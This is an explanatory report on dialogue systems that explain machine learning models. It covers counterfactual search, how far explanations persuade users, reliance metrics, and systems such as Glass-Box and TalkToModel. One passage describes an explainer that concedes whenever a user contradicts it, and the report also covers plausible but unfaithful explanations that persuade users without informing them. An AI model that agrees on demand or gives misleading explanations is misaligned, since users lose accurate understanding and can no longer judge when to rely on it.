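# Dialogue systems that explain machine learning models, and whether their explanations persuade users

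## What a dialogue explainer does, and what counts as persuading its user

A dialogue explainer is a computer system that answers a person's successive questions about a machine learning model in ordinary language. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of such models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Bank lending is a common test case. Suppose a model trained on past loans predicts that an applicant will not repay, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the dialogue explainer replies that her missing credit history counted most against her, and the size of the loan somewhat less. She then asks what would have changed the result. The explainer answers that the model would have predicted repayment if she had had a credit history and everything else had been the same.

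This report calls the model that made the prediction the explained model, because many newer dialogue explainers also contain a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, which conducts the conversation and plays no part in the prediction. The explained model's inputs are its features. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used a loan task with eleven features, including income, loan amount and credit history. The applicant's first answer came from a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature pushed this one prediction up or down. SHAP and LIME are common methods for computing these scores. Her second answer was a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction.

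A bank could give her the same information without a conversation. It could send a one-shot explanation, which is a fixed text or chart that she receives once and cannot question, or give her an explanation dashboard, a point-and-click screen that offers several explanation methods side by side or in tabs. The dashboard that He and colleagues built had five methods: a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general, a SHAP chart for the case at hand, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, a form for editing the application and running the model again, and a path through a decision tree. Their dialogue explainers used the same five methods and only added conversation as another way to reach them.

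### Why researchers turned to dialogue

Much of the case for conversation comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most builders of explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. His running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why a picture was labelled a spider instead of a beetle, the program should mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. A user who asks why it wasn't labelled an octopus needs a different answer, which is that the program can only label arthropods.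 The refused applicant may likewise be comparing herself with a neighbour who got a loan, or with her own successful application last year, and a single explanation with no chance for follow-up questions may address the wrong comparison.

People also select one or two causes from a very large number, and they choose with the listener in mind, which is part of what Miller means when he calls explanation social. He describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly knew about George already, and others knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants picked whichever cause they thought their partner did not know. Saying more than the listener needs can also weaken the effect of the relevant information. In work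 by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, and their predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant facts about him. The effect disappeared once participants heard that the facts had been picked at random, presumably because they no longer assumed that a speaker had a reason for including them. A chart that ranks all eleven features of a loan application risks diluting the relevant ones in the same way.

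The philosopher Douglas Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as one that transfers understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. In his example, Arlene shows Bob how to work the office photocopier. Bob knows photocopiers in general, so she does not start from the beginning. When he asks how to make two-sided copies of one-sided originals, she learns what he doesn't understand. Walton also warns that people who are confident they have understood can be badly mistaken. In later work, which Miller summarises, he therefore has the explainer close with an examination, asking new questions that the listener cannot answer just by repeating what she has heard. A further rule lets the parties stop for practical reasons, since otherwise a listener who never quite follows could keep asking forever.

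Real conversations seldom seem to reach an examination of whether the listener has understood. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) modelled explanation dialogues after coding 398 of them from sources that included press interviews, chatbot logs and US Supreme Court transcripts. In their model, an explanation can end when the listener acknowledges it or when the explainer has given it, and there is no test of understanding. A dialogue explainer that faithfully copies ordinary conversation will therefore tend to stop when the user says "I see", although Walton would start to doubt the user's understanding at that point.

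### Explaining, arguing and persuading

According to Walton, an argument gives the listener reasons to believe a statement she doubts, while an explanation helps her understand one she already accepts. The same sentence can serve as either. "The water is hot because the central heating is on", an example from Antaki and Leudar that Miller repeats, explains the hot water to someone who has just burned her hand. If the listener doubts that the water is hot, the sentence is an attempt to persuade her.

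Explanations of loan decisions have the same ambiguity. A refused applicant does not doubt that the bank refused her, so "because you have no credit history" explains the refusal. For a loan officer who has seen the application and the model's prediction but has not yet decided, "because the applicant has no credit history" is a reason to agree with the model. Participants in the study by He and colleagues were in the officer's position, so every explanation they saw could also work as an argument for the model's advice.

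Persuasion here means a change in a user's belief or decision towards the system's output, whether or not that output is right. It is not a fault in itself. An officer about to approve a ruinous loan is better off if the explainer persuades her not to. Whether it has also informed her is a separate question, which takes more than one measurement to answer because four outcomes that researchers often conflate do not always occur together.

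**Feeling that one understands** is usually measured with a questionnaire. A user who rates her understanding higher than it is has an illusion of explanatory depth.

**Objective understanding** is the measured ability to predict or correctly describe what the explained model does. The most direct way to test it is to show the user a new application and ask what the model will predict. Researchers often use other measures instead, some of which track understanding only loosely. For example, He and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and scored the answers against the SHAP ranking. A participant who adopts the model's criteria does well on this measure, so it reflects some persuasion as well as understanding.

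**Trust** is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers normally measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Understanding a system better may not increase trust in it. Miller recounts a study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which explanations that covered all the causes but got some of them wrong improved users' understanding of the recommender but lowered their trust.

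**Reliance** is the behaviour of following the system's advice in a decision, and over-reliance is following that advice when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to show how trust differs from reliance. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following his advice is her best option, or trust him in general and reject a particular piece of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

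### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the explained model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

For example, a loan officer is inclined to approve an application, but the model being explained predicts default, almost entirely because the applicant has no credit history. The dialogue explainer gives her a clear but false explanation, that the applicant's income is too low for the loan. A lender might reason that way, so she is convinced and refuses the loan. The next applicant also has no credit history but earns twice as much, so the officer expects the model to predict repayment. It predicts default again. The explanation changed her decision and made her feel that she understood the model, but left her worse at predicting it than if she had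 heard nothing. This is true whether or not the first applicant would have defaulted, because a correct prediction can come with a false explanation. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers have begun to account for this possibility in their measures.

A faithful explanation can fail in much the same way if nobody uses its content. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people sometimes take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. An officer who stops checking just because the system gives a neat list of reasons has learned nothing from the list, even if it is accurate.

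### Counting good and bad persuasion: RAIR and RSR

Counting how often users agree with the AI does not show whether it changed their minds, since some of them would have given the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having each participant decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They set aside every case where the first decision and the advice already agree, and compute two fractions from the rest. He and colleagues call them relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR):

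RAIR = cases where the user switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the user keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications and the AI is right on seven.

| AI's advice | Officer's first answer | Loans | What the officer does | Result |
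|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | Keeps her answer | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Switches on 2 | RAIR = 2/3 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | Keeps her answer on 1 | RSR = 1/2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer | Not counted |

She began with six right answers and ends with seven. An officer who gave the same first answers and then switched to the AI's answer whenever they differed would also end with seven, but her RAIR would be 1 and her RSR 0. Both officers have the same accuracy, which is a measure that 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report. Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance is that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Neither officer meets it, because the AI alone also gets seven.

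When there are only two possible answers, RAIR is the rate at which users who start out wrong switch after right advice, and one minus RSR is the rate at which users who start out right switch after wrong advice. For the first officer these rates are 2/3 and 1/2, so she switched only slightly more often after good advice than after bad. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will raise both rates, while one that helps her tell good advice from bad should raise RAIR without lowering RSR.

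The fractions can depend on very few cases. This officer's RSR depends on two loans, and RSR is undefined for a user who is never right where the AI is wrong. These numbers are realistic, since He and colleagues gave each participant ten loans, with an AI that was 70% accurate. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and got more cases by choosing the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Their classifier was 86% accurate overall, so participants saw far more errors than they would have in ordinary use. The fractions also leave out cases where the user and the AI agree. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so a false explanation could go unnoticed in those cases without changing either fraction.

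### What changes when an explanation becomes "conversational"

An experiment that compares a dialogue explainer with a chart or dashboard may vary up to three things at once. The dialogue explainer may use words instead of pictures, for example by naming the two most important features in a sentence where a bar chart would show all eleven. It may let users choose their questions, either by picking from a menu or by typing their own. It may also have a human-like manner, with turn-taking, greetings and the tone of a helpful colleague.

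Any of these can occur without the others. Miller stresses that an explanatory dialogue need not be verbal, as do Madumal and colleagues. A user can ask a question by clicking on part of an image and get another image as the answer. A printed letter can explain a refusal in words without allowing questions. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person writes the replies, so researchers can let users question freely before they have software that can handle it. The replies will probably also have a human manner, though.

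The conditions in He and colleagues' experiment show how these changes can overlap. Dashboard users could already choose among the five methods. The scripted dialogue explainer offered the same five through buttons and menus and still answered several questions with charts, so it mainly added a conversational manner and some guidance on what to ask next. The version that ran on a language model added both free typing and more fluent written answers. If its users behave differently from users of the scripted version, we cannot tell from the comparison whether the free typing or the more fluent answers caused the difference.

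## Counterfactual explanations and how they become sentences

Before a dialogue explainer can tell a refused applicant what would have changed the result, a program has to search for an altered version of her application that the model being explained would approve. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the standard way of setting up this search in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that a company could give without describing how its model works internally.

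A made-up lender shows how the search works. Its model computes

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.5 × years in current job

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 2.0. An applicant who earns 40, owes 15 and has spent 2 years in her job scores 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the lender refuses her. An income of 50 would close the gap of 0.5, and so would a debt of 10 or a third year in the job. Anyone can work this out from such a simple formula. A neural network offers no such shortcut, so the program has to search.

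### Finding the nearest approval

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. If x is the real applicant, x′ an altered one, f the model and y′ the desired output, the program looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part, the loss term, is zero when the altered applicant gets exactly the desired output, and it grows as the output moves away from that. The second part, the distance term, measures how much the program has altered her. λ sets the weight of the loss term relative to the distance term.

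Distance is hard to measure because a thousand dollars and a year have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person in the data lies from the middle, and add up the results. Suppose these deviations are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. The last column of the table shows the results for a second lender with the same formula, whose applicants' incomes vary more.

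| Change | Typical spread | Distance | Distance if incomes have a spread of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Debt from 15 to 10 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Years in job from 2 to 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first lender would tell her to stay in her job for another year, and the second would tell her to earn more, although both refused her for the same reasons.

Without scaling, the results can be absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, one student's GPA had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6, because GPAs cover a small range of numbers and changing them adds little to the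 distance. With scaled distances, his GPA stayed at 3.7 and only his LSAT score changed.

Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also keeps the explanation short. In the loan example, one unit of scaled distance can raise the score by 1.0 points through years in the job, 0.5 through income or 0.4 through debt, so the smallest total change that gets the loan approved changes only years. With squaring, one large change counts more than several small ones. The nearest approval would then have an income of 41.8, a debt of 14.4 and about eight and a half more months in the job, which is just as valid but much harder to explain.

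The result also depends on λ. With λ at 1, the best solution is to leave the applicant as she is, because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.25. At 10, the program adds 0.9 years to her time in the job, raising her score to 1.95, and at 100 it adds 0.99 years, for a score of 1.995. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ and searching again until the output is close enough to the target.

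### Offering several answers

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, argued that a single counterfactual is often of no use to the person who gets it, and that a varied set is more likely to include something she can act on. Their method, DiCE, searches for several at once. It minimises

average loss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

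Its loss term, unlike the earlier one, falls to zero once an altered applicant is safely past the approval threshold, since she needs a loan and not the highest possible score. The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, in which the entry for two counterfactuals is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). For a set of two at distance d, this comes to 1 − 1/(1 + d)². Two identical counterfactuals therefore score 0, two at distance 1 score 0.75, and two at distance 3 score about 0.94, so moving them very far apart adds little. Increasing diversity still tends to make the counterfactuals less close to the applicant, and no setting maximizes both diversity and closeness.

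Users can also restrict the search by giving a range for a feature or listing the features that may change. Mothilal and colleagues' examples show why this is necessary. They ran DiCE on a model that predicts whether people awaiting bail will reoffend, and one of its counterfactuals for an African-American defendant changed only the defendant's race. This is worthless as advice, but it is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, so a version meant for auditors should let race change. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that does not change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depended on.

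Nearly all the examples that DiCE returned on four datasets changed the prediction. To estimate whether they would help someone understand the model, Mothilal and colleagues replaced the person with a simple program that gives each new case the label of the most similar example it has seen. On census data about income, with four counterfactuals to learn from, the program scored 0.44 at recognising nearby high-income cases, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. LIME's approximation scored 0.19. The counterfactuals evidently contain useful information about the model, but a person may not extract it as a program does, and Mothilal and colleagues call for tests on people. DiCE remains in wide use. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a standard baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples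 Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on it.

### From a row of numbers to a conversation

The search produces a row of numbers. To turn it into a sentence, a program compares that row with the original, drops every unchanged feature, and puts the rest into a fixed pattern: "Your application was refused. If you had been in your job for three years instead of two, it would have been approved." Sokol and Flach (2018), in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*, call this a class-contrastive statement, because it contrasts the predicted class (refused) with another (approved). In their example, an applicant would have got the loan if they had been a skilled employee instead of an unskilled one. The model they explained was a decision tree. Sokol and Flach think decision trees can need explaining, although many people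 consider them understandable without further help. The path through a large tree can be a very long list of conditions, whereas the contrastive statement mentions only those that would have to change.

The applicant's reply can become a constraint on a new search. Suppose she answers that her contract ends in the spring, so she can't stay another year. The program fixes her years at 2 and finds that the nearest approval is now an income of 50, at a distance of 1.0. She says that she could earn 45 at most. With that limit, the nearest approval combines an income of 45 with a debt of 12.5. Its distance is 1.125, slightly less than the 1.25 for paying her debt down to 10 with no raise. The explainer needs to store only her list of constraints between answers. Glass-Box, Sokol and Flach's dialogue system, accepts questions with constraints like these.

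Counterfactuals also suit conversation because they are short and answer the contrastive kind of question that Miller described. They work for a model of any complexity because they don't describe its internals, and they are easy to check by running the model on the altered application. Mothilal and colleagues contrast them with methods like LIME, which explain a simpler approximation of the model and may misdescribe the original. A counterfactual is faithful to the model by construction, but only for a single altered applicant, and this guarantee covers the computed row, not necessarily its wording. A fixed template preserves the guarantee, but newer systems often have a language model put the row into words, as *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) does with sets from DiCE, and the language model can misstate it.

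### Choosing among true answers

A true explanation could cite the refused applicant's income, her debt or her time in the job. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce some form of sufficient reason. A higher income would be enough to get this applicant her loan, but it isn't necessary, because paying off debt would also work. If she hears only about income, she may well conclude that her income was the obstacle.

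Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the lender normally chooses how to compare the sizes of different changes. Scaling by spread doesn't measure how hard a change is for a particular person, so it is less neutral than it looks. The lender also decides which outcome to explain. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate and never mention that a different change would get her a lower one. Barocas and colleagues add that a counterfactual that highlights easy changes can hide that the decision depended mostly on something like race, and leave people believing they controlled the result.

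Letting the applicant ask for more answers shifts some of this power to her, which is a good argument for dialogue. It also gives the lender a reason to object. Barocas and colleagues warn that people who can explore enough changes will eventually work out the model. In the made-up example, the applicant can already tell from the first three answers that a year in the job is worth as much as $10,000 of income or $5,000 of debt.

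### Advice that does not work

Suppose the applicant hears that an income of 50 would have got her the loan, and she finds a new job that pays exactly that. Her years in the current job go back to 0. Her score is now 2.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.0, which is lower than before, and the lender refuses her again. In the new job she would need an income of 70. The explanation was true, but it assumed that only her income would change, and she could not meet that condition by changing jobs.

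Barocas and colleagues use the same combination of income and length of employment to show that features do not correspond neatly to actions. The mismatch can also work in her favour. If she stays for six months and gets a raise to 45, she reaches exactly 2.0 with a smaller raise than the explanation specified. People also don't know which features to leave alone, because a counterfactual lists only those that should change. If nobody has told her that the model uses length of employment, she has no reason to worry about it.

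Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so an applicant who waits a year to reach her third year in the job may face a different model. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour if the applicant meets its conditions.

Impossible suggestions are common when a program changes each feature independently. Mothilal and colleagues examined DiCE's counterfactuals for the income data and found that over a third of those that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they gave the person a higher degree without making them any older. Forbidding any change to education would also remove good advice, so they let users state causal rules, for example that more education means a higher age, and discard counterfactuals that break them. A rule that a new job resets the years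 to zero would prevent the trap above, if somebody thought of it in advance. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided relying on causal knowledge, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Causal knowledge also matters less for one use they had in mind, helping people spot errors in their data, because an applicant whose file shows the wrong income doesn't have to change jobs to correct it. The omission is serious for advice, though. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that unrealistic suggestions can waste people's effort and erode their trust in the system.

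### Mistaking the model for the world

A counterfactual can be true of a model and still mislead people about the world outside it. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. It is true that she would not trust him if he were not a Capricorn, but this is no evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish what would change an AI system's prediction from what would change the actual outcome. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used nine features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each feature; for example, the system would have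 predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn invented the features and deliberately included some that were unlikely to raise anyone's salary.

Participants who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom act on these features in the hope of a raise. But they did not differ significantly from people who saw only the prediction in how well they thought the features went with a high salary, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for education and type of employer, which people in every group already thought worth changing. In the previous section's terms, this is persuasion without information, because an accurate description of the system would not have given anyone a reason to buy a plant.

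A second experiment with 271 people replicated the effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes higher pay. Their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. A dialogue explainer could easily include such a warning, but these participants read it on a separate page and again before the questions, so one line at the start of a long chat may have less effect.

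### Negotiating what is possible

Fixed rules about feasibility will not fit everyone. Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals*, propose making such rules part of the conversation. They observe that people leave most of their premises unstated in everyday reasoning. If a colleague suggests walking along Walnut Street because it is shorter, she assumes that shorter routes are faster and that you want to arrive quickly. Berman and colleagues call these background principles topoi. A listener can reject one, as you might if it is sunny and you would like the scenic route.

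Their explainer would start with some topoi, such as that people cannot become younger, and add constraints from what the user tells it. In their imagined conversation, a bank's explainer first tells a customer who was refused a loan that he would need an income above €2,500 and a more qualified job. He replies that he can't easily get a better job, so the explainer proposes €3,000 in his present one. He can't reach that either, and no counterfactual now satisfies all the constraints. The explainer then drops its assumption about age and tells him that he would have got the loan if he were five years younger. The customer finds this useful because his partner might qualify.

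A system that silently excluded age would have had nothing left to offer, and the customer would not have learned that the model uses age. The job-change trap could be discovered in the same way. The unstated premise there is that the applicant can raise her income while everything else stays the same, and she is better placed than the lender to see that this is false. Berman and colleagues acknowledged that arguments with unstated premises can also be used to persuade or mislead. They presented the method as a sketch and had not yet built or tested it.

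### Two user studies from 2025

In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) present a system that adjusts counterfactuals in conversation. It explains a neural network that predicts a person's risk of heart disease. The language model GPT-4 Turbo conducts the conversation and calls DiCE to generate the counterfactuals, which may change only things a patient can influence, such as body mass index. If the user objects that a suggestion is impractical, the system looks for another. It also shows interactive charts of the patient's health data.

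The 34 participants had no technical knowledge of AI, and each played the part of a sample patient. Fourteen were novices with little experience of chatbots, and 20 had used them before. Twenty-eight participants found the main reason for a patient's predicted risk, 32 found a way to lower it, and 30 worked out what a specific change would do. The experienced users scored about 19% higher than the novices, a statistically significant difference. They also rated their understanding about 11% higher, while the novices rated their trust about 3% higher, but neither difference was significant.

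The novices seldom asked detailed follow-up questions and often just thanked the chatbot. About 29% of them used the charts to check its recommendations, compared with 65% of the experienced users. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on it too much, though they did not measure this. They also found no invented or harmful answers in the chat logs, so there may have been little wrong advice for the novices to follow. More importantly, no group in the main study received plain counterfactuals without the chatbot. The high success rates show that people can use this system, but the charts or the ease of the tasks might explain those rates as well as the conversation does.

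*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compares counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations in smart homes and offices, where devices follow explicit rules instead of a learned model. Its program favours changes the user can control, ranks the candidate counterfactuals by criteria such as how few changes they need, and fills in a sentence template.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell from the wording of a counterfactual explanation whether it is true. Alice walks into her living room, wants it dark, and finds the lamp on. Two rules are keeping it on, one because it is after 5 p.m. and the other because the sun has set. The explanation says the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But the rule that turns the lamp off in an empty room has priority 3, and the two rules that turn it on have priorities 4 and 2. One of those two outranks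 it whether higher or lower numbers take precedence, so the lamp would have stayed on. Even if the explanation were true, it would help Alice only if she were willing to leave the room.

For their user study, Trapp and colleagues recruited 17 people through personal contacts and showed each six scenes in which automation did something puzzling. In one, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. Participants ranked the two explanations and no explanation. They preferred neither type overall, but tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what had happened.

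Participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher than that of the counterfactuals, at 4.24 against 2.94. The counterfactuals scored slightly higher on content, at 3.65 against 3.53, but with 17 people that difference is too small to mean much. The template may partly explain the counterfactuals' low language score. One explanation it produced was that the air conditioning would be off if the door had been open for more than ten minutes and not all the windows were closed. Trapp and colleagues suggest using a language model to improve the wording. They reminded participants before each scene that every explanation was correct, so the rankings show which explanations people liked, not whether anyone would have noticed a false one.

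## Dialogue systems built from rules and query parsers

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a small voice assistant, from a Google hobby kit. To their knowledge, it was the first system to explain a machine learning model's predictions through dialogue (*Glass-Box*, 2018). Users played one of ten invented loan applicants by showing the device a printed card with a QR code. They could correct a detail such as the applicant's age, hear the decision, and then question it aloud or by typing. The model was a decision tree trained on the German credit data, a public dataset of loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks.

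### The questions Glass-Box accepted

When a user asked a plain "Why?", the system gave the shortest counterfactual. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes two ways to narrow this question. Users could ask "Why despite?" to get a counterfactual that left a named feature unchanged, or "Why given?" to get one that changed it. If they repeated a question, the system gave longer and longer counterfactuals until none were left. Users could also propose a change themselves by asking "What if?", and the system ran the decision tree on it. When they asked whether a decision was fair, the system looked for a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute, such as age or gender, and reported unfair treatment if it found one.

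A decision tree makes the search easy because each prediction comes from a leaf, the end of a path through the tree, and a known list of conditions leads to each leaf. Glass-Box compared the applicant's list with the list for every leaf that had the opposite outcome, and chose the leaf with the fewest differences. Suppose a tree approves anyone with savings, and otherwise approves only people over 25 who want to borrow less than 5,000. A 23-year-old with no savings asks for 8,000. Her path has two conditions, no savings and an age of 25 or under. The leaf for people with savings differs from her path in one condition, so Glass-Box would tell her that she would have got the loan if she had savings.

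The published distance ignores any feature that only one of the two paths tests. In this example, the leaf for people over 25 with small loans also counts as one change away, because the applicant's path ended before testing loan size. But to reach that leaf, she would have to be older and also borrow less. If a program used only the distance, it would tell her that being over 25 was enough, so the program also needs to run the tree on the altered application before it answers.

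Sokol and Flach chose a decision tree partly because its predictions and explanations come from the same structure, which guarantees that the explanations are correct. Such exact explanations also increase the risk that users will work out the model, because an answer that begins "had you been older than 25" reveals an exact split in the tree. They suggest limiting the number of questions or using vaguer phrases such as "slightly older", although vaguer phrases would also tell an honest applicant less.

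Sokol and Flach collected reactions from six AI experts at a conference and eleven visitors to a public research festival. Most enjoyed talking to the device, though some found its voice "slow" or "clunky" and switched to reading the answers. Many preferred the explanations they had narrowed down themselves over the default one. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the system or convince it that the decision was wrong. People also tended to apply one applicant's explanation to similar applicants, for whom it might be false. These were informal conversations with people who had chosen to try the device. Sokol and Flach had originally planned a questionnaire comparing the counterfactuals with the bare decision tree, which would have been better evidence of whether the dialogue informed anyone.

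### Protocols for asking, explaining and objecting

Some visitors wanted to argue with Glass-Box, which did not support this. A dialogue protocol specifies which moves each side may make and which moves may follow them. Madumal and colleagues derived a protocol from the 398 recorded conversations described earlier, and it allows arguments. After a question, the explainer may explain or ask what the user means. The user may then acknowledge or dispute the explanation, or ask a follow-up question. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation, in which the two sides can concede, counter or explain further before they return to the original topic. In the transcripts, people often argued with each other during explanations but hardly ever argued with chatbots.

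A Wizard-of-Oz study tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and a hidden person put its predictions into words. Of 101 explanation dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, dialogue moves overlapped, as when a player started an argument right after asking a follow-up question.

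The hidden person had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players could depart from it. The result shows that the protocol accommodates how people talk, but not that it leads to good explanations. In one exchange, the assistant predicted that the opponent would build towards Houston. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed, adding that the opponent was now looking at El Paso. The protocol allows the explainer to concede but has no rule for when it should. An automatic version would need one, or it might agree with anyone who contradicted it.

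Stepin and colleagues, in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, started from argumentation theory instead of transcripts. Their dialogue game is for models that follow explicit rules, and their main example is a model that sorts beers into styles by colour, bitterness and strength. The program first states that a beer is a Blanche. If the user asks why, it answers that the colour is pale and the bitterness low. The user can then ask what bitterness means, which numbers count as "low", or why the beer is not a stout. She can also reject an explanation and ask for another. Each request has a scripted answer, and a scripted refusal for when the program can't provide one.

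The program keeps lists of the questions the user may still ask. Once it has defined bitterness, it removes that question until a new explanation comes up. This avoids repetition, but it also means that after the user has moved on to stouts, she cannot return to the explanation of why the beer is a Blanche. One participant in a pilot study complained of getting stuck in this way.

| | Madumal and colleagues | Stepin and colleagues |
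|---|---|---|
| Basis | Recorded conversations | Argumentation theory |
| User's questions | Open | Why, why not, definitions, number ranges |
| Can the explainer ask questions? | Yes | No |
| Response to an objection | Concession, counter-argument or further explanation | The next explanation on a ranked list |
| End of the dialogue | An explanation, an acknowledgement or the end of an argument | The user accepts or rejects the prediction |

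An alternative explanation in the beer game may not answer the user's objection. In the example dialogue, the program first explains that the beer would be a porter if it were brown. When the user is not satisfied, the program replies that the beer would be a porter if it were brown and of "session" strength, the weakest category. If the first explanation was true, the brown colour was already enough, so the second adds an unnecessary condition. A user who doubted the first explanation has no better reason to believe the second.

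The game is stricter about alternatives to the original "why". A decision tree reaches each prediction by a single path, so the program has to refuse requests for a different explanation, which would misdescribe how the prediction was made. The wording is less exact, because the program replaces the tree's numerical conditions with the closest everyday term. "Low" bitterness, for example, covers values from 7 to 21. If the tree's condition is a bitterness of at most 10, a beer at 15 is described as "low" but fails the condition. The user would find this out only by asking for the numbers.

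The example ends with the user saying he now trusts the prediction and the program thanking him. His statement shows whether the dialogue persuaded him. In Walton's closing examination, the program would instead have asked him to classify another beer.

### TalkToModel: turning a question into a query

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a dialogue system for any model that sorts the rows of a table into classes. TalkToModel translates questions into a small formal language with operations for selecting rows, changing values, making predictions, ranking features, finding counterfactuals and summarising errors. For example, "which three features matter most for people over 35?" becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Because the operations combine freely, TalkToModel can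 answer such a question even if its designers did not plan for it, unlike a protocol with a fixed list of requests.

A parser translates questions into queries. Slack and colleagues used T5, a language model from before ChatGPT, and trained it separately for each dataset. They wrote 687 templates that each pair a question with its query and leave gaps for feature names and values. Filling the gaps from a new dataset usually gives 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. T5 writes none of the text that the user reads.

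One sample conversation is about a model that predicts diabetes from eight features. The user asks what it predicts for patients older than 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. The parser must turn this into a query that selects patients over 30, predicts, raises BMI by 10 and predicts again. T5 generates the query piece by piece, and at each step the program sets the probability of anything ungrammatical to zero, so the finished query always follows the grammar. The grammar allows only numbers from the user's message, here 30 and 10, so the query cannot contain a threshold the user didn't give.

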